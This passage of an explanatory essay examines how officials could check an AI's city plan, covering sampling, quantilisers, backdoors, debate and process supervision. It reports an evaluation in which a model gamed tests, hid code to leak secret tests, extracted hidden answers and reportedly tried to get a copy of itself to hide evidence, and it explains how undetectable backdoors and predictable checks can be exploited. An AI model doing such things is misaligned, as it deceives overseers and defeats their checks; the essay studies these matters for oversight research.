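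- For every $u$, the set of states with $C(s)\le 0$ and $U(s)\ge u$ is compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result doesn't depend on how the robot searches, but it assumes that the robot pursues its objective all the way, and this assumption matters a lot in practice. If the law guaranteed the courts £8 million, the AI would stop there, and the city would end up 0.28 better off than it began. So a minimum for each thing that the score omits would be a good safeguard, if the official could list them all.

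The paper gives two remedies. The first is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. But the robot would then have to avoid affecting a large and mostly unknown set of things. The second is for people to keep changing the objective. They include the attributes that currently do the most good per unit of resources, let the robot improve those for a while, and then choose again. In the example, an extra million pounds at the start does about twice as much good in the other services as in the courts, so the AI's score is fine to use until all ten budgets reach £10 million.

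This second method guarantees improvement only if the robot makes efficient trade-offs, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react, and doesn't interfere with their attempts to correct it. Without the efficiency assumption, the robot might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain in its score, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off immediately. If the official approves a ten-year plan all at once, he has no chance to change the score, which he would have if he approved one year at a time.

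If no page mentions the courts, a fresh sample of pages can't reveal that the courts have run out of money, but a new question can. Once the AI has fixed its plan, the official could ask it to add a line to each of the 300 sampled pages about whether the resident could get a hearing if her landlord evicted her illegally. He would have to think of the question, but the AI could not have taken it into account when searching for a plan.

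### Samples that a planner can foresee

If a planner knows which 300 residents the checkers will draw, he doesn't need a good plan to pass the check. He could give each of them £100,000 for £30 million in total, while doing the same for the whole city would cost £100 billion. The forecasts for those 300 people would be true, and the checkers would pass every page they read.

This can also happen without any intent to cheat. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 plans, each of which would ruin a different 1% of residents, and the official compares them all using the same 300 names. About 49 of the plans will happen to ruin nobody on his list. If he picks one of those, his sample will show no harm, but the plan will still ruin 10,000 other residents. Drawing a new sample for the chosen plan would expose the harm 95% of the time.

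The AI must therefore fix the plan before the draw, as well as the forecasts, which were also fixed beforehand in the Colorado elections. Otherwise it could learn which names were drawn and move a clinic closer to some of those people, which would make their good forecasts accurate. If the city doesn't want to publish a million private pages, the AI can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan and the forecasts, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered a word. The draw must then come from something the AI can't predict, such as dice. A computer's random-number generator may not be suitable if the AI can work out its starting value.

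A planner can anticipate the questions as well as the names. If the checkers always ask about homes, food, safety and medicine, he can neglect everything else without being caught. The official could also choose some questions at random, or choose ten of the 300 residents for a month-long investigation instead of an hour's reading. Ten investigations would be too few to show that hidden harm is rare (finding none in all ten would rule out only rates above about 26%), but they would make it riskier for the planner to rely on the checkers' habits.

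With these precautions, a fresh random sample completely solves the predictability problem. The 1% limit is the same for a plan that beat 10,000 others as for one that somebody wrote in an afternoon, but it applies only to bad parts that the checkers would recognise.

### Plans that suit the checkers

Suppose one plan in 10,000 saves a lot of money in a way that causes harm the residents' pages never show, such as using a cheap pipe lining that slowly poisons people. The savings pay for better flats and shorter waiting lists, so this plan's pages look better than any other plan's. An official who considers ten ordinary plans has a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. An AI that searches 10,000 has a 63% chance, and if it finds one, that plan will get the highest score. Halving the score to correct for the optimizer's curse gives no protection, because this error is much larger than the normal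 distribution allows for.

A fresh sample won't help either, because every page would pass. This can happen even if the AI doesn't know that the lining is poisonous and doesn't want to deceive anyone.

Recent AI systems have raised their scores in ways that the people who set the task would not accept. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. But the model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

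The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

- Counting them as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours).
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

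METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup, though it thinks the prompts and exact task wording can affect the rate. OpenAI also acknowledges in its own documentation that the model sometimes cheats, Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

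The standard method counts cheating as failure only if somebody detects it, so the 11.3 hours could still be too high for honest work if METR missed any. METR is somewhat reassured that the cheating was so visible, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It would worry more if future models seemed much better behaved, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misbehaviour.

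This was one model on software tasks, which have hidden tests and expected answers that a city plan lacks. But the city may well be in a worse position, because METR had the model's written reasoning and could look for forbidden shortcuts, while a checker reading a page about a dialysis patient has no list of what would count as cheating.

### Choosing at random from the best plans

The official could limit these dangers by asking the AI to optimise less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposed a design called a quantiliser. It picks at random from the top-scoring fraction $q$ of ordinary plans instead of taking the plan with the highest score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced the design with the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether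 it causes a crash.

An ordinary plan might be one that a competent human planner could have written. Suppose that a share $p$ of ordinary plans would fail disastrously in some way that the score doesn't show. In the worst case, every failing plan scores well enough to be in the top fraction, so

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{top } q) = \frac{P(\text{failure and top } q)}{q} \le \frac{p}{q}.$$

If 100 of 10,000 ordinary plans fail, at most 100 of the 1,000 top-ranked plans fail, so a plan chosen at random from those 1,000 has at most a 10% chance of failing. But the 100 top-ranked plans could all be failures, so there is no such limit for a plan chosen at random from the top 1%.

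The table combines this limit with the assumptions used for the optimizer's curse. The middle column gives the average true value of the chosen plan, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan, excluding the disasters.

| How the official chooses | Average true value | Highest possible failure rate if 1% of ordinary plans fail |
|---|---|---|
| Any ordinary plan at random | 0 | 1% |
| At random from the top half | 0.6 | 2% |
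| At random from the top 10% | 1.2 | 10% |
| At random from the top 1% | 1.9 | 100% |
| The best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 100% |

Under these assumptions, choosing from the top 10% gets slightly more than half the benefit of choosing the best of 1,000 and keeps some protection. The limits are for the worst case. If failure were unrelated to the score, the failure rate would stay at 1% in every row. But in the poisonous pipes example, the failing plans score well because of what makes them fail, so the worst case is the one to plan for.

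Selection also makes it more expensive to establish that a choice is safe. If the official has examined $n$ random ordinary plans and found no failures, the rule of three says that $p$ is at most $3/n$, and the limit for a quantiliser is

$$\frac{3}{nq}.$$

With $n = 300$ and $q = 10\%$, this is 10%. Getting it down to 1% would take 3,000 clean checks for the top 10% of plans and 30,000 for the top 1%. If the AI picks the best of 10,000 plans, the chance that its pick fails is at most $10{,}000p$. Keeping that below 1% requires a failure rate below one in a million among ordinary plans, which would take about three million clean checks to establish. Each check has to cover a whole plan and be good enough to discover whether the plan fails.

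The guarantee also depends on the ordinary plans being fairly safe. If the AI generates those plans itself, they may include things that no human planner would try. Repeated use weakens the guarantee too. An official who uses a quantiliser once a year for ten years, with a 10% chance of disaster each time, has a 65% chance of at least one disaster if the risks are independent.

The official can't find $q$ by reading the plan, because the AI could have written the same plan on its first attempt or chosen it over a million others. To know how far to discount a clean sample, he has to learn how the AI chose the plan, perhaps from records of its search that somebody else keeps.

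### Whether people can judge the plan at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that checking an advanced AI's output is mostly hopeless. In a list of reasons to expect AI to be lethal, on MIRI's website, he argues that a plan from such an AI would work partly because of facts people don't know, so they couldn't use their own knowledge to predict its results. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to somebody from the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold. The AI would also consider options people had never thought of, and could deceive them by choosing what to show them. Using a second AI as the checker might not help if the two could strike a deal.

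For the pipe lining, this seems right. If the AI invented it using chemistry that nobody else knows, a checker who spends an hour on a resident's page won't learn what the lining does to her kidneys. But most of the plan might be less exotic. Checkers can understand a clinic's staffing rota, even if a much better planner wrote it. Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with AI systems far more capable than people, taking actions drastic enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He even says that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field. That looks too strong for problems with a definite answer, though he could reply that few problems in planning a city have one.

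Paul Christiano is more hopeful, because he thinks that evaluating something is often easier than producing it. Placing 40 clinics so that every resident lives within 20 minutes of one could take an enormous search, but once the AI proposes a map, a computer can check all one million journeys fairly quickly. Reviewers also don't need to think of everything in a plan themselves. They can compare it with rival plans and take advice from critics. But Christiano isn't claiming that evaluation is always easier, since his work on latent knowledge is about cases in which people can't evaluate the result.

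John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubts that checking a solution is in general easier than producing one. In computer science, for example, anyone can write a program that will eventually stop, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will. The writer can choose a program simple enough to understand, while the checker has to deal with any program they are given. Similarly, it would be easy to write a short benefits rule that leaves nobody without money for food, but it could be very hard to find out whether the AI's 400-page benefits code does the same. A computer can test the map of clinics for each resident, but it can't check in the same way that no part of the code will interact badly with another.

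In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides reasons for trusting something into those that focus on the output and those that focus on the process that made it. Testing whether a solar cell produces electricity checks the output, while trusting it because its maker has produced many good ones relies on the process. An independent auditor's report counts as a check on the output, but a report from an auditor whom the maker funds and staffs doesn't, because its reliability depends too much on the maker's.

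Most checks rely on both the output and the process that produced it. A few rely only on the output. For example, multiplying two numbers to see whether they are factors of a third works whoever supplied them. But the standard tests for a solar cell may be reliable only because ordinary companies make solar cells. A superintelligent AI might be able to make one that passed every test and didn't work. Carlsmith suspects that people with AI assistants could still check much of what they want from advanced AI, including a cure for cancer, by looking at the output. They would also need some checks on the process, to rule out faked data and tampering with the measurements, but he thinks these will often be easy.

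This division fits the city better than a general verdict on whether checking works. The 300 pages, which are a check on the output, are good evidence about homes and food if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone, but poor evidence about the pipe lining. To judge the lining, the official would want to know where it came from, whether an independent laboratory had tested it, and how many other plans the AI rejected in its favour. He could also refuse to use it until the AI had taught the city's chemists how it works, which Carlsmith suggests as a way of handling more advanced technology. A rival city that didn't wait for this would have its new pipes sooner.

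None of the four positions includes a measurement of how often checkers would catch a plan like this one. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for plans that use unfamiliar science or come from a deceptive AI, while Christiano's is strongest when a harm would show up in a single place the checker can look at.

### Low stakes and irreversible mistakes

Checkers don't have to catch every mistake if the mistakes are small and the AI can learn from them. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average behaviour over a long time. For example, if an AI that schedules a city's housing repairs sends the plumber on the wrong day, somebody waits a bit longer, and the developers can retrain the AI.

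Suppose a system makes 1,000 appointments a day, and a change in the city causes it to start getting 5% of them wrong. Checkers who examine 30 random appointments a day have a 95% chance of finding at least one error within two days. If retraining takes another five days, the system will make about 350 bad appointments before the fault is fixed.

Christiano makes this precise. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one decision could cost, assuming that the AI makes good decisions afterwards. Let $k$ be the number of decisions that it makes before it can learn from an earlier one, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The goal is for the AI's total shortfall, compared with an AI that always tries to do what people want, to be at most on the order of

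$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

The average shortfall per decision is then about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which falls as the AI makes more decisions. With $k = 10$, after 10,000 decisions it is about a tenth of the loss from the worst mistake, and after a million it is about a hundredth.

The argument assumes that somebody can score the decisions well, and Christiano wants to study the low-stakes case partly because it isolates the problem of how to do that. Training methods provably meet this kind of limit when the error they minimise is a convex function, roughly one shaped like a bowl. Neural networks don't satisfy that condition, so for them he offers only informal reasons to expect a similar result. His argument is about continued training on new data and doesn't require random selection of cases, though random checks are a natural source of data. Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) describes a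 procedure much like prediction-augmented evaluation, with a trained model as the forecaster.

The limit is useless if one mistake can destroy the city. If $\rho$ is the value of the whole city, $k = 10$ and there are a million decisions, the limit allows a shortfall of 10,000 times the city's value. Random checks of an AI that operates the dam could show that it gets 99.9% of its decisions right, and retraining could improve on that. But if one of its mistakes floods the city, retraining on that mistake comes too late to prevent the flood. The official would need to keep decisions that could flood the city away from the AI, or make them reversible, for example by adding a second barrier downstream.

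An AI can also make a situation high-stakes by acting quickly to gain control or interfere with its own training. Small decisions can still add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days. An AI could still ruin that world in a thousand small steps if people didn't understand any of them. Continued checking helps only if the checkers can tell that a step is bad.

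A commenter on Christiano's post now thinks current techniques have mostly solved the low-stakes problem. The cheating in METR's evaluation is a reason to doubt this, at least for long software tasks, because people could detect much of it, yet OpenAI's training had not removed it.

By this standard, approving a ten-year plan all at once is a single high-stakes decision, even if the plan consists mostly of bus routes and repairs. The city could lower the stakes by approving the routine parts for a few months at a time and checking what actually happened. The dam, the sale of the waterworks and any change to how the city elects its mayor would still be high-stakes decisions.

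### Planted failures that no feasible test can find

Some failures stay hidden no matter how often the city tests. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train a program for deciding loan applications. The bank tries the program on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last few digits of the amount requested. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

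Their first construction uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent an electronic message. The program treats some of the unimportant digits in each application as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the program gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. Only someone with the key can produce a valid signature. If one 256-bit code worked for each application, a random guess would succeed about once in $10^{77}$ tries. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who can only submit applications and read the answers could not feasibly find even one application on which the altered program and the original differ. Someone who sees a few applications with valid signatures still can't sign a new application.

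Inspecting the program might reveal this backdoor, since the program has to contain the code for checking signatures. But for two simple kinds of machine learning, Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from someone who has the whole trained program and its training data. The dishonest company follows the agreed training procedure but tampers with the random numbers the procedure starts from. Telling the resulting program from an honestly trained one would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

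The proofs concern failures that somebody plants on purpose. They don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar, or that a backdoor in a large modern model could be hidden this well from inspection. They also depend on the unproven but widely trusted assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. But they show that nobody can promise, in general, that enough testing will find every serious fault.

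The company that supplied the city's forecasting AI could have planted such a trigger. The AI would then give accurate forecasts for every plan the city used to test it, and a fresh random sample of those forecasts would show no errors. But it would forecast excellent results for any plan whose budget contained the right sequence of pence.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider ways to disable a backdoor without finding it. Training the AI a little more may not work, because backdoors of the signature type can survive it. The supplier could prove that it carried out the agreed training with honestly chosen random numbers, but this is hard to arrange if the client also relies on the supplier to design the training. Or the client could add random noise to each input, for example by changing every budget line by a few pounds before the AI reads it, which can destroy a signature in the pence. This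 works only if the client knows roughly how large the hidden changes could be, and a supplier who knew about the noise could put the signature in the thousands instead.

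## Restructuring claims so that few checks suffice

A random check is unlikely to find one bad page among a million, because the other pages show no sign of it. Some claims can be restated so that a single error affects nearly everything a checker might look at. For others, an opponent can search for the error and show the checker where to look.

### Freivalds' test

Suppose the AI has to work out the demand for 1,000 services in each of the city's 1,000 districts. Table $A$ lists how many households of each of 1,000 types live in each district, and table $B$ lists how much each type uses each service. The AI multiplies the two tables and reports the product, $C$. Each of the million entries in $C$ is a sum of 1,000 products, so the usual method takes a billion multiplications.

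If one entry of $C$ is wrong, a checker who recomputes a random entry has a one in a million chance of finding it. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a far better test. The checker picks a random list $r$ of 1,000 zeros and ones, and sees whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Multiplying a table by a list takes only a million multiplications, so one round takes about three million. The two sides always match if $C$ is correct, and they differ at least half the time if it contains any error.

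A two-by-two case is small enough to do by hand. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}4&6\\10&13\end{pmatrix}.$$

The last entry of $C$ should be $3\times 0+4\times 3=12$, not 13. The checker could draw any of four lists:

| $r$ | $Br$ | $A(Br)$ | $Cr$ | Finds the error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
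| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | No |
| (0, 1) | (0, 3) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (2, 4) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Yes |

The same thing happens in a table of any size. Suppose the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is wrong by $d$, and hold every number in $r$ fixed except the $j$th. Switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two sides in row $i$ by $d$, so at least one of the two choices leaves a nonzero gap and exposes the error. The probability that twenty independent rounds all miss the error is at most $1/2^{20}$, less than one in a million. Those rounds take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

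The checker still has to read all three tables, so he saves only arithmetic. The AI also has to hand over $C$ before he draws $r$, or it could put its errors in columns that $r$ multiplies by zero. The test checks only whether $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$. If $A$ leaves out the people who sleep in stairwells, $C$ will pass every round even though it understates the demand for shelters.

### Probabilistically checkable proofs

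Sometimes a checker can also avoid most of the reading. Quanta Magazine's *How Computer Scientists Learned to Reinvent the Proof* (2022) uses the example of a restaurant bill for a million computer scientists. A diner who doubts the total would normally have to add up every line. In 1992, six computer scientists proved that someone can always rewrite such a bill, or any computation or mathematical proof, so that a few queries are enough to check it.

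A few random checks aren't enough for an ordinary proof, because a proof of a false claim may contain just one error. A computer can translate the question of whether a claim has a proof of a given length into a list of simple conditions, each involving three yes-or-no values. The proof then consists of values that meet every condition, and anyone can show an error by pointing to one failed condition and its three values. But as *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* explains, a proof of a false claim may fail only one of $n$ conditions, so a checker who tests one at random has a 1 in $n$ chance of finding the failure.

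The remedy is to spread the error out with an error-correcting code. Suppose a bill has three amounts, 2, 5 and 10. The restaurant plots them at positions 1, 2 and 3, finds the quadratic curve that passes through them ($x^2+1$), and writes down the curve's height at positions 1 to 1,000. If the third amount had been 11, the curve would have been a different quadratic. Two different quadratics agree in at most two places, so at least 998 of the 1,000 numbers would have changed. Someone comparing the two versions at one random position would notice the difference 99.8% of the time, even though only one of the three amounts had changed.

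A full system needs a good deal more than this. A cheat might write down numbers that don't lie on any such curve, so the checker needs a quick test for that, and the rules of logic have to become conditions on curves. The result is a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, define it by two properties:

- If the claim is true, some proof passes the check every time.
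- If the claim is false, every purported proof fails at least half the time.

The PCP theorem shows that such proofs exist with a fixed number of queries, however long the original proof is. In a version by Johan Håstad, the checker reads three bits and rejects a false claim almost half the time. Twenty rounds, or 60 bits, would miss a false claim only about once in a million. Unlike an error-free sample of pages, the second property gives a guarantee about *every* purported proof, including one that an optimiser has searched for, so a planner who tries ten thousand fake proofs can't find one that usually passes.

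Early PCPs were impractically long. According to *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs*, an optimistic estimate for Håstad's was $n^{106}$ bits, where $n$ is the length of the ordinary proof. Later constructions reduced the length to a little more than $n$, and Quanta Magazine reports that cryptocurrency software now uses descendants of PCPs to verify large batches of transactions.

But the theorem applies only to formally stated claims whose ordinary proofs a computer could check in a reasonable time. "This woman will get dialysis in year ten" isn't such a claim, because no axioms and rules of deduction lead from the text of a plan to what happens to her. The AI could use a PCP to prove that it ran an agreed computer model of the city on agreed data, and that the model's output was the million pages it handed over. This would be useful because it would rule out pages the AI had made up, but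 the official would still depend on the model just as much.

### Debate as directed checking

If nobody can put a claim into such a form, an opponent may still be able to find what is wrong with it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks as the winner the system that said the most useful true things. Once trained, a system can answer questions without a debate.

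In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge might have been sure of the answer after each statement and changed his mind at the next, so the debate should continue until one side can say nothing more that would change his mind. The full case for Bali or Alaska includes countless branches of argument, but the debate follows only the branch that both sides think decides the question.

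Counting shows more exactly why one branch can be enough. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven prime numbers up to 16, when there are really six. Bob asks her to split the claim in half:

1. Alice says there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure.
2. She says there is one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the second figure again.
3. She says there is one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob disputes 15–16.
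4. She says that 15 is prime and 16 isn't. The judge divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses.

If Alice's total is false, her figure for at least one half must also be false. The judge has to do only one addition per halving. A dispute about a million numbers would take 20 halvings, after which he would have to test one number.

The official can use this method on the claim that no resident is badly off. Alice defends the claim, Bob names the resident he thinks is worst off, and the judge spends an hour on her page. If only one resident in the city is badly off, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of including her. If Bob finds her 90% of the time and the judge then recognises the problem 80% of the time, checking only the resident Bob names reveals the problem 72% of the time.

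Bob can also point out problems that no randomly chosen page would show. For example, he can point out that the plan has both hospital generators out of service in March, and the judge can look up the two dates. He can ask what happened to the courts' budget even if no page mentions courts. This seems to me the biggest advantage of debate over sampling, because the official doesn't have to draw up a list of what might go wrong.

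The drawback is that a failed objection is informative only to the extent that Bob is capable and determined, whereas the bound from a random sample depends on the draw and the checker. If Bob names a resident who turns out to be fine, the official learns something about the other 999,999 only if Bob would have named a worse case had there been one. Bob might be unable to find one, or he might be colluding with Alice. An official who isn't sure could spend 100 of his 300 hours on Bob's nominations and 200 on random pages. If those random pages were clean, they would still put an upper bound of about 1.5% on the share of bad parts.

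Irving and colleagues describe the power of debate by comparing it with classes of problems in computer science. Write $H$ for a judge who can do any reasonably short calculation, $q$ for the question, $x$ for Alice's statement and $y$ for Bob's reply. A judge who hears only Alice can settle questions of the form "is there an $x$ that $H$ would accept?", a class called NP. With a reply from Bob, the question becomes

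$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y),$$

which asks whether Alice can say something that survives every possible objection. With more turns, debate can settle any problem in the much larger class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

This assumes perfect play by both sides and a judge who never gets a simple step wrong. Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy and leave the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They may also have to rule on things they don't understand, such as one inference, in a proof of several thousand pages, about mathematical objects they have never heard of. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that readers will probably find this example unsettling.

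### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob always knows which half is false because he can count the primes himself. But Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that in real debates, a dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion out of steps that each looked reasonable. The honest debater could be sure that one of the steps was wrong without being able to say which. Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Their debates were between people and mostly covered simple but counterintuitive physics questions, according to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

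For example, a quick test can prove that a 600-digit number isn't prime without revealing any of its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She splits the range of possible factors in two and says that neither half contains one, which she can do without knowing where the factors are. Bob knows she's wrong, but unless he can factor the number, he has to guess which half to dispute. Narrowing the range to a single candidate takes about 1,000 halvings, and if the number has only two prime factors, one wrong guess loses him the debate.

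The judge could run the quick test himself in this case, but most false claims have no such test. He can't side with Bob whenever Bob says there must be a mistake somewhere, because Bob could say that about a sound argument too. For example, Alice could break the claim that a ten-year plan is safe into 10,000 plausible statements, and Bob might know that such plans usually fail but not know where this one will.

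Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras responded first with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They assume that a step-by-step procedure would settle the question, that a debater can run it, and that some of its steps require a person's judgement. For the city, the procedure might be to ask, for each of the million pages, whether a person would find that life acceptable, and to count the refusals. Alice runs the procedure and hands over her full record. Bob runs it too and names a step she got wrong, and a person judges only that step.

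Under these assumptions, the honest debater needs little more computation than the procedure itself, even if the dishonest one has vastly more. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the procedure. The result also holds for judgements that vary by chance, if small changes in their probabilities don't change the final answer much. Bob no longer has to search for a hidden flaw, because he has a procedure to follow. But this doesn't help when nobody has a workable procedure for settling a claim, and there may well be none for settling whether the plan is good.

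In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the same three researchers let Alice, the prover, choose how to divide the claim into smaller ones, but they give Bob, the estimator, an easier job. He gives each smaller claim a probability. Alice then has to pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither of them knows where the flaw is, Bob can give every smaller claim the same slightly reduced probability, and Alice can't show that he is wrong about any of them because she doesn't know which one is flawed either.

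By their theorem, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as the opponent if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion much. Suppose an argument needs 1,000 independent steps all to be true. The conclusion is certain if every step is certain, but only 37% likely if each step is 99.9% likely. The debate would then depend on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point in each step, which is too small for either side to establish. A small error can likewise overturn the claim that no hospital will ever lose power during surgery. The claim that fewer than 2% of residents will be badly off is more promising, since a mistake about one resident hardly matters.

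### Experiments with judges

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only six pixels of each picture. With six random pixels, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each named a digit, then took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not fake. The judge then decided between the two digits. The honest player won 88.9% of the time. That rate fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, which is another reason to make planners commit themselves before anyone checks them.

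*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* tested debates between people. The debaters had read a story and argued about a question on it, quoting the text to a judge who hadn't read it. The judge gave probabilities instead of picking an answer, so he could remain undecided after a confusing debate. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

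In a similar test with AI debaters, Khan and colleagues (2024) reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help from debaters. The models in these experiments are now well out of date, but all three designs show that debate has helped with questions where the judge lacked information that the debaters could reveal but not invent.

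*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested how much this mattered. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, but the results were mixed when the debaters had the same information as the judge and were only better at reasoning. The city's checkers have less information and are also weaker at reasoning, and debaters arguing about the future have no text to quote from.

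Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied disputes closer to those that officials face. Two AI systems debated factual claims about COVID-19 before human judges who often already had strong opinions. Debate made the judges about 10% more accurate overall than advice from one AI did. The gain was about 15% for judges with mainstream beliefs and 5% for sceptics, so judges' prior beliefs seem to matter in practice as well as in theory.

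None of these experiments tests the case that worried Barnes and Christiano, in which a skilled liar builds a long argument around a flaw that the honest side can't locate. Short disputes about a story leave little room for such an argument.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains the system through debate, then keeps training it while it works. Four claims have to hold:

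1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

Each of these still needs work. For the first, the developer has to show that the system didn't hold back its best arguments throughout training, since training can't reward arguments the system never tries. The theorems and the experiments with judges bear on the second, as does the unsolved part of the obfuscation problem. Continued training is meant to support the third, which requires people to keep judging some debates correctly as the work changes. Buhl and colleagues call the whole argument a sketch and list these gaps as open research problems.

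The fourth claim restricts the argument to low-stakes settings, such as a laboratory that can repeat an experiment if a result turns out false. Even once finished, this safety case would justify using the AI to draft bus timetables well before it justified a single vote on the dam.

### Checking steps as the AI takes them

A checker could also examine how the AI makes its forecasts instead of judging the finished forecasts. Ought, a research organisation that built an AI research assistant, distinguishes systems trained on final results from systems whose individual steps people supervise. One of its examples is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them. They had no earlier launches of the same telescope to rely on.

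Ought makes this argument especially for long-range forecasting, because results arrive too late to train on. For the dialysis patient, the AI might look up how many similar clinics opened on time, find out whether the region trains enough nurses, estimate how her illness will progress, and combine the answers. A checker can judge each step today. He may notice that the AI used figures from another country, even though the final estimate of 3% looks sensible.

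Some evidence from mathematics suggests that this helps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared a model trained on people's labels for each step of a solution with one trained only on whether the final answer was right. When each model picked the best of many attempted solutions to the same problems, the one trained on steps picked a correct solution 78% of the time, against 72% for the other. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the two models were trained on different sets of solutions. The result also may not carry over to forecasts, because a line of algebra is much easier to judge than a step in a forecast.

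Good steps can still add up to a bad plan. The plan for the two generator repairs, for example, could be bad even if each repair followed the maintenance manual exactly. The steps must also be the ones the AI used to reach its forecast. If it reached the forecast some other way and wrote the steps afterwards, checking them doesn't test its real reasoning. Ought would limit this problem by keeping each component small and its role understandable. It also concedes that developers will be under strong pressure to do the opposite, because training a whole system on its final score usually improves the score while making the separate components harder to interpret. A commenter on its post doubts that the people who maintain such a system would resist that pressure.

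Process supervision and debate combine fairly well, since Bob could look for the worst step in the AI's method as well as the worst page in its output. The checker would then at least not have to read 50 steps for every resident.

### Guarantees relative to a world model

The most ambitious proposal would replace sampling with proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe systems with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

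For the city, the model might cover the power grid, the generators and the repair schedule, and the specification might be that no operating theatre loses power more than once in a million years. A proof would cover every hospital, month and combination of failures, so it would reveal the two repairs in March even if nobody had thought to ask about them. The official also wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a simple program could check it, as Lean does for mathematics.

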